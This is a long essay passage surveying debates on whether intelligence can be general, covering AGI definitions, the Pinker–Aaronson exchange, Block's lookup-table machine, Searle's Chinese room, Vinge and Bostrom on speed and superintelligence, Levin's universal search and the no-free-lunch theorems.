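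Those who argue that general intelligence is a set of special intelligences are right that humans can master only a sliver of all possible tasks, but this says little about humans in particular. There are more than 10³⁰⁸ ways to assign a yes or a no to every string of ten bits, and almost all of them follow no pattern that anyone could use. A mouse, a person and any future machine would each master only a minute fraction of all possible tasks of this kind. Because that fraction is close to zero for all of them, we can't use it to judge whether a person is more general than a mouse.

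### Measuring how fast a system adapts

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research. They argue that a definition should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the popular definitions of AGI fail. Hassabis has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues call this inconsistent, because it uses the word "general" but covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones. They think OpenAI's definition, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would need an endless series of tests.

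Their alternative is superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans cannot do. They propose to measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They see no point in testing a system on every possible skill, because the list is endless.

This proposal captures a difference that scores on fixed tasks miss. Two systems may do equally well today even though only one could learn a new job by next week. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said that current models still cannot learn from experience, although he would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier.

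Measuring speed of adaptation does not remove the problem of weights. Suppose one system learns each of ten new tasks in a day, while another learns nine of them in an hour and never learns the tenth. Which system adapts faster depends on how much the tenth task matters and how well a system must perform to count as having learned a task. Goldfeder and colleagues limit their definition to tasks with "utility", but they leave utility undefined and suggest that economic value or social agreement might settle it.

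Their proposal is also closer to Hassabis's position than the tone of the exchange suggests. They concede that a definition of generality based on adapting to any given task resembles their own, and they object mainly to the word "general". A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would be able to learn an enormous range of tasks, and many people would happily call that ability general.

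There is more disagreement about how to build such a system. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that resources spent on one task are not available for another, so a specialist should usually beat a generalist of the same size. Their example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed solely to predict the shapes of proteins. They expect a system that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist, unless it is divided internally into specialists. They add that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero. But the argument assumes that effort spent on one task does not help with others, which is often false.

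### Does "not universal" mean "not general"?

In ordinary English, "general" means covering a wide range, not covering everything. A general store sells many kinds of goods, but not every kind. If "general" meant "able to do everything", nothing would be general, and "special" would be just as useless, because it would apply equally to a thermostat and to a person. We would still need some way to say that the person has a wider range than the thermostat.

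The AI researcher Julian Togelius (2021), in *Copernican revolutions of the mind*, gives two reasons to deny that human intelligence is general. The first is that no individual can do more than a minuscule part of what humanity can do. Togelius says that he cannot intubate a patient, repair a jet engine or dance a tango, and that life is too short for anyone to learn most such skills. The second is that there are tasks no unaided human can do at a useful scale, such as searching a database or finding the prime factors of a large number. Some people reply that a human could in principle do them by carrying out a computer's instructions one at a time. Togelius answers that human memory does not reliably store millions of arbitrary symbols, and that anyone who tried to mine a meaningful amount of Bitcoin with paper and filing cabinets would die before succeeding.

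These examples show that human intelligence is not universal with any realistic amount of resources. Togelius goes further, saying that we know of no general intelligence and have no good argument that one could exist. This conclusion follows only if general intelligence has to cover every task.

Togelius also points out that people designed airports, cash machines and rental cars to suit the limited reasoning and shared habits of other people. This helps a traveller land at almost any airport in the world and manage to buy a coffee and rent a car. Part of the apparent versatility of the human mind therefore comes from its surroundings. If so, a test that puts a machine in a human office and asks it to cope is less neutral than it looks.

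### One mechanism or many

Even if we agree that humans have a very wide range of abilities, we can still ask where that range comes from. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby distinguished dedicated intelligence, which solves a fixed set of problems, from improvisational intelligence, which works out solutions to new ones. They proposed that evolution produced improvisational intelligence by bundling many dedicated systems together and adding machinery to combine their results, so that people can improvise by using specialised parts.

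Steven Pinker took a stronger position in an essay hosted by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). He called the concept of general intelligence meaningless and suggested defining intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. Under this definition, the same basketball strategy is intelligent for a team that wants to win and stupid for one that wants to lose, and a change in the rules can make a good strategy bad. Since no physical system can know everything about its world, Pinker concluded that there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected AI to produce better and better gadgets, but no superintelligence.

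Pinker's conclusion doesn't follow from his definition, because we can't infer how many abilities people have from how many things they do with them. A shopkeeper and an astronomer have different goals and work in different environments, but both add numbers, and it would be odd to say that each has a separate ability to add.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence or of superintelligence. Instead, he gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics Einstein knew in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. Aaronson then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and others, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves, and asked whether anyone would refuse to call the result superintelligent.

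Pinker replied that speed helps little with problems that grow exponentially, as truth tables do, and he thought the search for scientific theories must be one of them. He said that progress depends on looking in the right part of the space of possible theories and on experiments that faster thinking cannot shorten. He also said that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", and that Einstein's proposal for a world government in the early 1950s would not have been wiser if he had produced it in seconds.

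Aaronson had the stronger argument about the search for theories. He pointed out that a simulated Einstein would already have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts, and that the extra speed would add to it. Pinker's point about experiments still holds. But even if we accept Aaronson's whole example, it doesn't show that intelligence is one thing. A faster Einstein would still be weak wherever the real one was, which may be why Aaronson included von Neumann and Austen, making his superintelligence a team of people with different talents.

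The two continued their debate in July, in Aaronson's *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. Some machines can fly and others can see with X-rays, but they use different technologies, and no single advanced physiology provides flight, X-ray vision and cold breath together. Aaronson answered with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a device for talking to friends, playing music, keeping a calendar and doing difficult calculations. The sceptic could reasonably have asked why one "superpower" should enable such different things, but one kind of machine does enable them all.

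This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that different tasks must need different machines. Pinker could still answer that a phone plays music and keeps a calendar with separate programs, each of which people had to write. His picture of separate gadgets is harder to defend now, though. He wrote in 2022 that nobody was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer email or write legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake one. People now use language models for both, often the same model. That doesn't show whether the model has one mechanism or thousands, but it does show that a developer can sometimes get many skills from one training process without designing a gadget for each.

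In a 2017 essay on why an "intelligence explosion" is implausible, the AI researcher François Chollet had already argued that intelligence is situational. According to a reader's comment on Aaronson's post, he held that a problem-solving algorithm makes sense only with respect to a specific problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of superintelligent AI, replied that a mind doesn't have to cope with every conceivable world. The actual world is very orderly, he argued, so a method that exploits its regularities can work in a great many places. His argument weakens the inference from "no method is best for every possible problem" to "no method is good for most real ones", but leaves open how many methods a mind needs.

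### Is general intelligence compact?

*Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, turns this into a question that evidence could help answer. General intelligence is compact if there are algorithms that efficiently handle the kinds of problems found in the real world and are not assembled from narrower ones. The definition requires efficiency because trying answers at random would eventually solve any problem with a finite number of possible answers. The rival hypothesis is that general intelligence is an ensemble that works by selecting, creating and combining narrow problem-solvers.

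If intelligence is compact, a mind that gets better at making predictions in one field should reliably get better in others, whereas if it is an ensemble, the mind has to learn each field more or less separately, so any one improvement brings only small gains. The post infers that AI would advance much faster if intelligence is compact, though its author admits being unsure which hypothesis is true.

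For humans, the post leans towards the view that general intelligence is a set of special intelligences. Damage to one region of an adult's visual cortex can destroy the ability to tell faces apart but leave the ability to tell objects apart, and a very rare condition does the reverse. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. Both findings would be hard to explain if people used one general method for recognising things. However, in people born blind the visual cortex takes on other work, such as reading braille, so the same tissue can evidently learn different jobs.

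Perhaps the adult brain is an ensemble built by a more general learning process. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, suggested similarly that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module might be a module for acquiring skills, which does little by itself but produces specialised modules for whatever tasks arise. Another reader asked what to call an intelligence that specialises in creating specialised intelligences. If it could do so for a wide range of tasks, it would be hard to deny that it was general, even if each intelligence it created was narrow.

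### The price of breadth

Breadth may also have drawbacks that outweigh its benefits. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* explores this with a toy model in which a mind has scores from 0 to 100 for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and its power is the product of the three. The product reflects the idea that a more balanced rival would overpower any mind with a very low score in one area. A mind with scores of (50, 50, 50) has a power of 125,000, while one with (100, 100, 1) has only 10,000. If power were the sum instead, the lopsided mind would win by 201 to 150. The ranking therefore depends on how one thinks the abilities work together, even when the scores are fixed.

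The post then turns to how hard each mind is to build. Suppose that (10, 10, 10), (20, 20, 5) and (100, 5, 5) all take the same effort. Their powers are 1,000, 2,000 and 2,500, so the extreme specialist is the most powerful even though the rule favours balance. Teamwork may not help either. If joining a (100, 5, 5) mind to a (5, 100, 5) mind produces only (21, 21, 5), the pair has a power of 2,205, less than either had alone.

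These numbers are made up and serve only to show that such a world is possible. One commenter thought that human history counts against the argument. People have trained themselves in hundreds or thousands of fields, including chemical engineering and programming, for which evolution never produced a specialised species. The commenter asked why building a general intelligence and then letting it specialise worked so well if it is such a poor method. The author replied that a minimum of understanding and planning may achieve a lot, and that human societies took a long time to build up the power they have now. Both things could be true, since a modest common ability may be enough to get started, with accumulated knowledge supplying much of the power that came later.

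### The falcon and the whale

In *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, on the website of their book, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares argue that there is a real common capacity. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale can dive miles below the sea, but neither could survive in the other's place. Humans have flown faster than the falcon and dived deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed. Human ancestors did not evolve to fly and had no experience of the deep ocean, so Yudkowsky and Soares credit these achievements to the versatility of the human mind.

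The argument works well against the view that each human achievement has its own inherited ability. No ancestor ever had to build a submarine, so people could not have inherited the knowledge of how to build one and must have learned it. But learning might still draw on several inherited abilities, such as spatial reasoning, language and skill with tools. Building a submarine or a rocket also takes many people rather than a single mind.

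Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans cannot learn to do everything that is physically doable, so they are not defending universality. Like LeCun, they give chess as an example. They also say that generality comes in degrees. Deep Blue could not play draughts or Go, whereas the algorithms behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could also play excellent chess, and the same approach did well at Atari video games. None of these programs could fetch milk from a shop, but the later ones were more general. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody yet has a mature formal theory of what "more general" means.

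Their best illustration of a common capacity is of two people, Alice and Beth, who have both moved to a new town. Alice memorises the turns for each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can also drive somewhere new, avoid traffic or help plan the streets of another town.

The map helps to answer the claim that a system must divide its effort among its tasks. A town with 20 places worth visiting has 190 pairs of places, each needing a route. If a shop opens, someone memorising every route would have 20 more to learn, but Beth only has to add one mark to her map. When tasks share a structure, a mind only has to learn it once. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have something in common, but add that it can do harm when they compete for the same capacity. A map of the town doesn't help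 with a crossword, and nobody knows how much of what people do shares enough structure for one ability to cover it.

### Degrees without a single line

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel accept that intelligence comes in degrees but reject a single scale. They hold that an intelligence is more general the more kinds of goal it can reach by using information, and the more kinds of environment it can reach them in. Even the simplest goal-seeking system succeeds in some cases, and no finite system succeeds in all, so they find "no sharp break between the narrow and the general".

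They also think that there are too many kinds of goal and environment for anyone to list and weight them without being arbitrary. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, they say, but another formula that is about equally plausible would give a very different result. This is the same difficulty as with abilities A and C, on a much larger scale. They don't think that human performance solves it either, because using the tasks that people favour as the standard means choosing one set of weights among many. Human plans fail almost immediately in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and people are poor at echolocation compared with dolphins.

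"More general" can still have a reasonably firm meaning without an agreed scale, provided that nearly all sensible ways of weighting tasks give the same answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". A person can't do everything a chess program does, since the program plays better chess, but the program would come out ahead overall only if chess were given an absurdly large weight. Where sensible weightings disagree, there may be no fact about which of two minds is more general.

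Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to produce many cases of that kind. They call human-like patterns of strength and weakness "familiar intelligence" and unfamiliar patterns "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence might far surpass people at one task and fail at another that any child could do. It need not pass through a roughly human stage as it improves, so someone waiting for that stage could miss how capable it had become.

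Chilson and Schwitzgebel's evidence includes adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people see no difference, but an image-recognition program gives them a wildly wrong label. They cite experiments in which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken such mistakes to show that the programs understand nothing, but people also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, and nobody takes those to show that humans lack general intelligence.

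If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, Descartes was wrong to treat a machine's failures at some tasks as proof that it has no reason. They also caution that a high score on an IQ test does not show that an AI system has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people. Testers therefore have to sample many kinds of task before they can say much about a system's range. A strange mistake still counts as a failure at the task in question. If a car mistakes a pedestrian for something else, the mistake is dangerous even if the car was responding to a real feature of the image.

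## Thought experiments about time, memory and cost

The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis depends partly on what it means to say that a mind can do something "in principle".

### What "in principle" allows

Philosophers distinguish general abilities from specific ones. A pianist on a train has the general ability to play a waltz but not the specific ability, because there is no piano in the carriage. Someone who has never had a lesson lacks even the general ability. So when we attribute a general ability to someone, we ignore obstacles outside the person. When we say someone can do something in principle, we usually also ignore some limits inside the person, such as memory and lifespan, and it is hard to say which internal limits we may ignore.

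We can't ignore all of a thinker's limits when judging its capacities. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that surgeons might conceivably have given Jimmy Carter a womb. If having a capacity to do something meant only that one might possibly do it, Carter would have had the capacity to bear children. Block concludes that the capacities someone has differ from those they might have had. A person with a notebook is plainly the same thinker with more storage, but a person with a redesigned brain may have capacities that the original person only might have had. Extra memory inside the head falls somewhere between these two cases.

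Linguists ignore internal limits when they say, following Noam Chomsky, that people can understand sentences of any length and that only boredom, distraction, limited memory and death stop them. Block accepts this way of talking but notes that it assumes memory could be enlarged without changing the mechanism that understands language. That is true of a Turing machine, whose rules are separate from its tape. In a brain, memory and language processing may be so entangled that "the same mechanism with unlimited memory" describes nothing. Deutsch's claim that technology can equalise speed and memory relies on a similar assumption.

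General abilities also come in degrees. A pianist who gets through a waltz nine times in ten has more of the ability than one who gets through it half the time. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007) defines a system as having a general capacity if it would succeed on more than a set share of all possible inputs, including those that nobody ever tries. Shieber uses 50 per cent as his example and says that others might prefer 80. Whether a system has the capacity therefore depends on a threshold that someone chose, as with a pass mark.

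### A machine that has memorised every conversation

Block wanted to refute the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one of the two people always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences typed so far, and so on.

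This machine passes any hour-long test. The judge could spend half an hour teaching it a newly invented card game and then play against it, because the programmers have already written out that lesson and that game, along with every other possible one. Block nevertheless thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun.

Block argues that the machine is mindless because its processing is too simple, though he admits that he can't say what richer processing would consist of. His argument doesn't depend on who wrote the replies, since he says the machine would be just as mindless if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not the quality that one person has more of than another, so he doesn't use the example to compare amounts of intelligence.

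The table would be enormous. With 30 symbols (the letters, a space and three punctuation marks), there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴⁷⁷, strings of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page of text. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of the strings are gibberish, so this figure overstates the table's size. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, which implies about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, strings that read like ordinary English. Block also describes a smaller table that stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the number of entries depends only on what the judge types. If the judge types 500 of the 1,000 characters in ordinary English, the table needs about 10¹⁵⁰ entries, still 10⁷⁰ times the number of atoms. Block's own rough figure for the full hour is 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

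### Efficiency as evidence

Shieber agrees that Block is right in principle, since no conversation can logically rule out a hidden table. But he thinks physics can rule one out for practical purposes. On a generous estimate, the universe could store no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, and he regards 10¹²⁰ as more accurate. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ possible passages of about 140 English words, so a table covering them all would not fit in the universe. Speaking 140 words takes less than a minute at an ordinary pace. Even if the universe could hold 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as much as the generous estimate, about four minutes of talk would be enough to rule out such a table.

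If a machine's builders knew which conversations the judge was going to have, they could store just those few. Shieber deals with this by treating the conversations as a random sample. Suppose a machine replies sensibly in more than 75 of 100 conversations. If it could handle no more than half of all possible conversations, its chance of doing this would be below about 1 in 500. For more than 750 out of 1,000, the chance would be around 1 in 10²⁷. The judge can therefore be confident that the machine would also handle most of the conversations they never had. It can't have memorised them all, so it must somehow use a small store of information to handle a vast number of cases.

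The weak point in Shieber's argument is its assumption that the judge's questions are a random sample. Real judges ask predictable questions, and a builder who can guess them needs a much smaller program. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and turning the user's sentences back into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Shieber's argument works only when the judge can ask anything and uses that freedom.

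Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, uses the table against a different opponent, the physicist Roger Penrose, who has argued that no computer could do what human mathematicians do. Any conversation a person could hold has a limited length, so a table covering all of them would be finite, and a computer with enough memory could use it to pass the Turing test. Since a suitable program exists, anyone who says that machines can't pass must claim that they would need impossible amounts of time or memory. Aaronson thinks that some differences in quantity are so vast that we have to treat them as differences in kind, such as the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

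Aaronson is more cautious about making efficiency part of what a mind is. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that a compact program that could pass the test would have to contain representations of concepts and some capacity to learn and reason, because nothing else would explain how it could pass with so little storage. He finds this argument extremely interesting, but is reluctant to say that compactness could make a program conscious.

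Aaronson is more willing to include efficiency in the idea of knowledge. When he wrote, the largest known prime number was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. "The next prime after that" also refers to exactly one number, and it is easy to write a program that would eventually find it. Yet nobody would say that mathematicians knew the next prime. Aaronson suggests this is because they had a fast method of producing the digits of the first number but not of the second. Similarly, many people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1,591. If he is right, whether we count someone as knowing an answer depends partly on how long they would take to produce it.

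Efficiency can also be a sign of insight. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each. Written as a logical formula, the problem has one simple statement for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, which makes 1,001,000 statements, and the number of rows in its truth table has more than 300,000 digits. Aaronson describes how the logic-solving programs of the time would have tried one arrangement after another without identifying why all of them had to fail. A person who sees why can finish in seconds, because they have understood something that a clerk filling in the rows has not.

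### Why size doesn't settle the matter

Block anticipated the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He answered that he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, which a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute. He asked readers to imagine a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible, so that the whole table fits into a space the size of a human head. Shieber replied that, according to current physics, a region can hold only a limited amount of information, however finely matter divides. This limit makes the machine impossible in our universe, though still conceivable.

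The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a problem multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett therefore wanted to define intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly without such an explosion. Block replied that if "averting" an explosion means postponing it for long enough, a compressed lookup machine might count as intelligent, perhaps one that uses only the 850 words of Basic English. If it means avoiding the explosion entirely, humans may not count, since our own methods may also cause one on long enough problems.

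The dilemma is less of a problem for someone who defines ability relative to a stated budget. A person or machine then only has to postpone the explosion, and what matters is how many tasks it can handle before its resources run out. By this definition, a lookup machine within the budget must count as good at the conversations it covers. But it fails abruptly at the end of the hour, when the next sentence is not in the table, whereas a person who has talked for an hour can usually go on for another ten minutes.

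Block also offered counterexamples that involve no combinatorial explosion. One is a robot whose computer contains a complete theory of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would do next. He thought the robot was arguably not intelligent, because it would handle descriptions of your thoughts without thinking them. According to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this went too far.

Suppose memory were free, so that a lookup table could be head-sized, fast and cheap to build. The table would still seem mindless, and if it is, the reason can't be the resources it uses. A better explanation is that its entries are unrelated to one another. The entry for 7 + 5 doesn't help with 7 + 6, whereas someone who can add uses the same method for both. In our universe, a system can't cover so many cases compactly unless each of its parts serves many cases, so compactness is good evidence of that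 kind of organisation. Efficiency can therefore help us infer intelligence from behaviour, but we don't have to include it in the meaning of "intelligence". A defender of task effectiveness could still say that in a world of free memory, looking things up would be a perfectly good way of being intelligent.

### A room that is too slow

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules for matching and copying symbols and passes back answers that Chinese readers find sensible. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the person runs one but understands no Chinese.

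Critics who make the speed reply point out how long a person would take to run the program by hand. Suppose a good answer to "How are you?" requires 10¹⁵ elementary steps. At one step a second, working nonstop, the person would need about 32 million years. Running such a program would be nothing like the scene we tend to picture, in which someone shuffles slips of paper for a few minutes. If our impression that nothing in the room understands Chinese depends on that picture, we shouldn't trust it.

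The philosopher William Lycan made a similar point about size in reply to one of Block's other examples. Someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a brain would see only molecules bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they added up to an experience. Block agreed that this changes people's intuitions. He took it as a warning not to rely on intuitions without asking where they come from, but he thought a redesigned example could avoid the problem.

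The speed reply weakens a reason for denying that the room understands, but gives no reason to think that it does. It can also be read in two ways. The first is that slowness only misleads onlookers and speed is no part of understanding, so a room that takes 32 million years to reply might understand Chinese perfectly well. If speed is instead part of understanding, the slow room does not understand, and Searle was right about it, though not for the reason he gave. The first reading is easier to defend, because the second requires explaining why the same steps produce understanding only when they happen faster.

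Slowness would still affect what such a mind could accomplish. A mind that needed a year for each thought could play chess by post against a patient opponent, but it could not cross a road. Its task effectiveness would depend on how fast its surroundings changed.

### A fast dog

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He evidently expected that it would not. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weakly superhuman", and kept "strong superhumanity" for something more than added speed.

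Even the weak kind could be formidable. Vinge described a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. While they spend one minute considering a request, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next one. Vinge thought the prisoner would soon find a way out. Speed gives the dog and the prisoner the same extra time, but only the prisoner's way of thinking can turn it into an escape plan.

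How much a computer gains from extra speed also depends on its method. With a truth table, even a huge increase in speed lets it handle only a few more statements. If a method's work grows with the square of the size of the problem, a computer that is a million times faster can handle a problem 1,000 times as large. No increase in speed helps if the method would never reach the answer.

This is a good reason not to equate intelligence with processing speed, but the example is weak evidence about what separates dogs from people. A human who spent a thousand years alone from infancy, with no language and nobody to learn from, might not produce much insight either. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up. We would then have to decide, as with Carter, whether the insight belonged to the dog or to a mind that the dog might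 have had.

Imagining a dog with a thousand years to learn also can't settle the larger dispute, because both sides can explain the result. Deutsch can say that the dog lacks the program for creating explanations, so more time wouldn't help it. Someone who holds the scalar view can say that the dog's ways of learning have a narrow range, and that a slightly better learner would get slightly further.

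### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways of surpassing human minds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, describes the other two. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work that divides into parts. It improves when more minds join or when they are better organised. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people can't do in practice, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to our advantage over other animals.

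Suppose a museum has a thousand letters in a familiar language. One extremely fast translator or a thousand ordinary ones could translate them in an afternoon. If each letter contains the key to the code of the next, the thousand translators have to wait for one another, and only the fast one is much quicker than a single ordinary translator. If the letters are in a script that nobody knows how to decipher, both may fail, and the museum needs someone who can see what the others have missed.

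Bostrom calls the tasks that suit a system its direct reach. Its indirect reach also includes what it could eventually do by creating other systems. He holds that the three forms of superintelligence differ in direct reach but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. Like Deutsch's similar claim about equalising speed and memory, this does not address how long catching up would take.

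The fast dog also shows that indirect reach depends on skill at designing minds. However fast its mind runs, a dog that never learns to design minds can't extend its abilities by building a better one. A system may therefore have to reach a certain level of this skill before its indirect reach extends much beyond its direct reach. Reaching that level could have dramatic consequences even if the necessary skills had improved gradually, so a sudden change in what a system achieves would not show that its intelligence had changed in kind.

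The words "in practice" are essential to the definition of quality superintelligence. If such a mind ran on a program, a person with endless paper and time could carry out that program by hand and, in that sense, produce the same answers. Quality is therefore hard to tell apart from speed unless time and memory are limited. Under such limits, the three forms of superintelligence can be distinguished, and it makes sense to ask whether a particular gap is due to speed, numbers, memory or method. Thought experiments can't answer that for dogs and people, because whoever imagines the fast dog also decides what it will fail to learn. Nobody can run a real dog's mind a thousand times faster, but researchers can give the same computer program more time or memory and measure what changes.

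## What the theorems of computation and learning show

Mathematicians can prove that some facts about what programs gain from extra time hold for all programs. Both sides of the dispute about general intelligence appeal to such theorems. Each theorem holds only under exact conditions, which people tend to forget when they apply it to minds.

### A method for every problem with checkable answers

Some answers, like the factors of 1,591, are much easier to check than to find. The same is often true of proofs and timetables. In 1973, Leonid Levin published a single method that solves every problem of this kind. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract, but let him include it in a paper about another result.

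The method runs every possible program side by side and checks their answers, so nobody needs to know in advance which program is right. Each program is a string of bits, and no program is the beginning of another. A program's share of the computing time halves with each extra bit. In a toy language with only four programs, 0, 10, 110 and 111, the shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1. If program 110 would find the answer in 5 steps on its own, it will have run those 5 steps by the time the whole search has taken 40.

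If a program of l bits can find and check an answer in T steps, Levin's search takes about 2ˡ × T steps. The factor 2ˡ depends on the length of the program but not on the size of the problem. So if a fast method of factoring exists, the search can factor numbers of any size at most a fixed number of times more slowly than that method, even if no human ever discovers it. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) applies this bound to AI agents and admits that such a general solver seems too good to be true.

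The drawback is the size of the factor, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a program of 100 bits (less than 13 characters of ordinary text). If that program solves a problem in a microsecond, Levin's search would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years, roughly three million times the age of the universe. Most useful programs are much longer, which makes the factor even larger.

Researchers have tried to remove this factor. Marcus Hutter's *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* describes a method that, on large enough problems, is only about five times slower than the fastest program that can be proved correct. But the method also adds a large fixed amount of running time, so it is no more practical on problems of realistic size. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the search time could grow more slowly with program length, but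 *The program is still there* (2026) still treats Levin's bound as the standard one.

Knowledge of the problem does help. In *Towards Practical Universal Search*, Schaul and Schmidhuber gave short codes to programs built from a few powerful instructions suited to one domain. If this shortens the right program from 100 bits to 20, the slowdown factor falls to about a million, and the microsecond becomes about a second. A searcher can split its time equally between the new codes and the old ones, so other problems take only about twice as long as before. But there are only about a million strings of 20 bits, so only a tiny fraction of programs can have codes that short. A searcher that can solve every checkable problem in principle is therefore fast on only a limited range of them.

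A learned sense of which moves are promising has the same effect. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) describes a version of Levin's search that explores sequences of actions, guided by a policy that assigns each one a probability. The more probable the policy makes the solution, the lower the limit on search time. Suppose a puzzle takes ten moves, with four options for each. A policy with no preferences gives the right sequence a probability of about one in a million. A policy that gives each correct move a probability of one half raises this to 1 in 1,024, which cuts the limit by a factor of about a thousand.

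Levin doubts that the factor has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping about in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they must have "quite efficient and quite universal guessing algorithms built-in". Each wasted bit in the brain's code would double the search time, so the code would have to be very economical. He sees a hint of this in how much people agree about which ideas are neat and which are cumbersome, though he says it is only a feeling. Another explanation is that centuries of mathematics supplied the short codes, since the people who proved Fermat's theorem started with notation and earlier results that no brain has at birth. Levin accepts that such achievements are collective.

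Levin's theorem supports the categorical view by drawing a real boundary between searchers that will eventually find any checkable answer that any program can find and searchers that will not. But a few lines of code are enough to cross that boundary, and the resulting system would be useless without good codes or a good policy. The theorem also does not show that universal explainers are possible. Nobody has a quick and reliable test of whether an explanation is good, so Levin's method would have no rule for when to stop.

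### Eight ways to label three points

A learner faces a different difficulty, because it must predict cases it has not seen and cannot tell from its data whether the predictions are right. The "no free lunch" theorems address this difficulty. David Wolpert and William Macready's well-known theorem of 1997 concerns optimisation, the search for the input that gives the best result. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that the version for learning from labelled examples is older. A very small case shows how the learning version works.

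Suppose three points, A, B and C, each have the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to guess the label of C. One learner, the copier, always guesses that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
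| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Both learners are right in four of the eight cases. No other rule would do better, because each pair of labels for A and B appears in exactly two rows, one where C is 0 and one where C is 1. Any guess for C is right in one row and wrong in the other. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) generalises this to k possible labels, where every learner's average error on unseen points is (k − 1)/k. With ten labels, the average error is 90 per cent.

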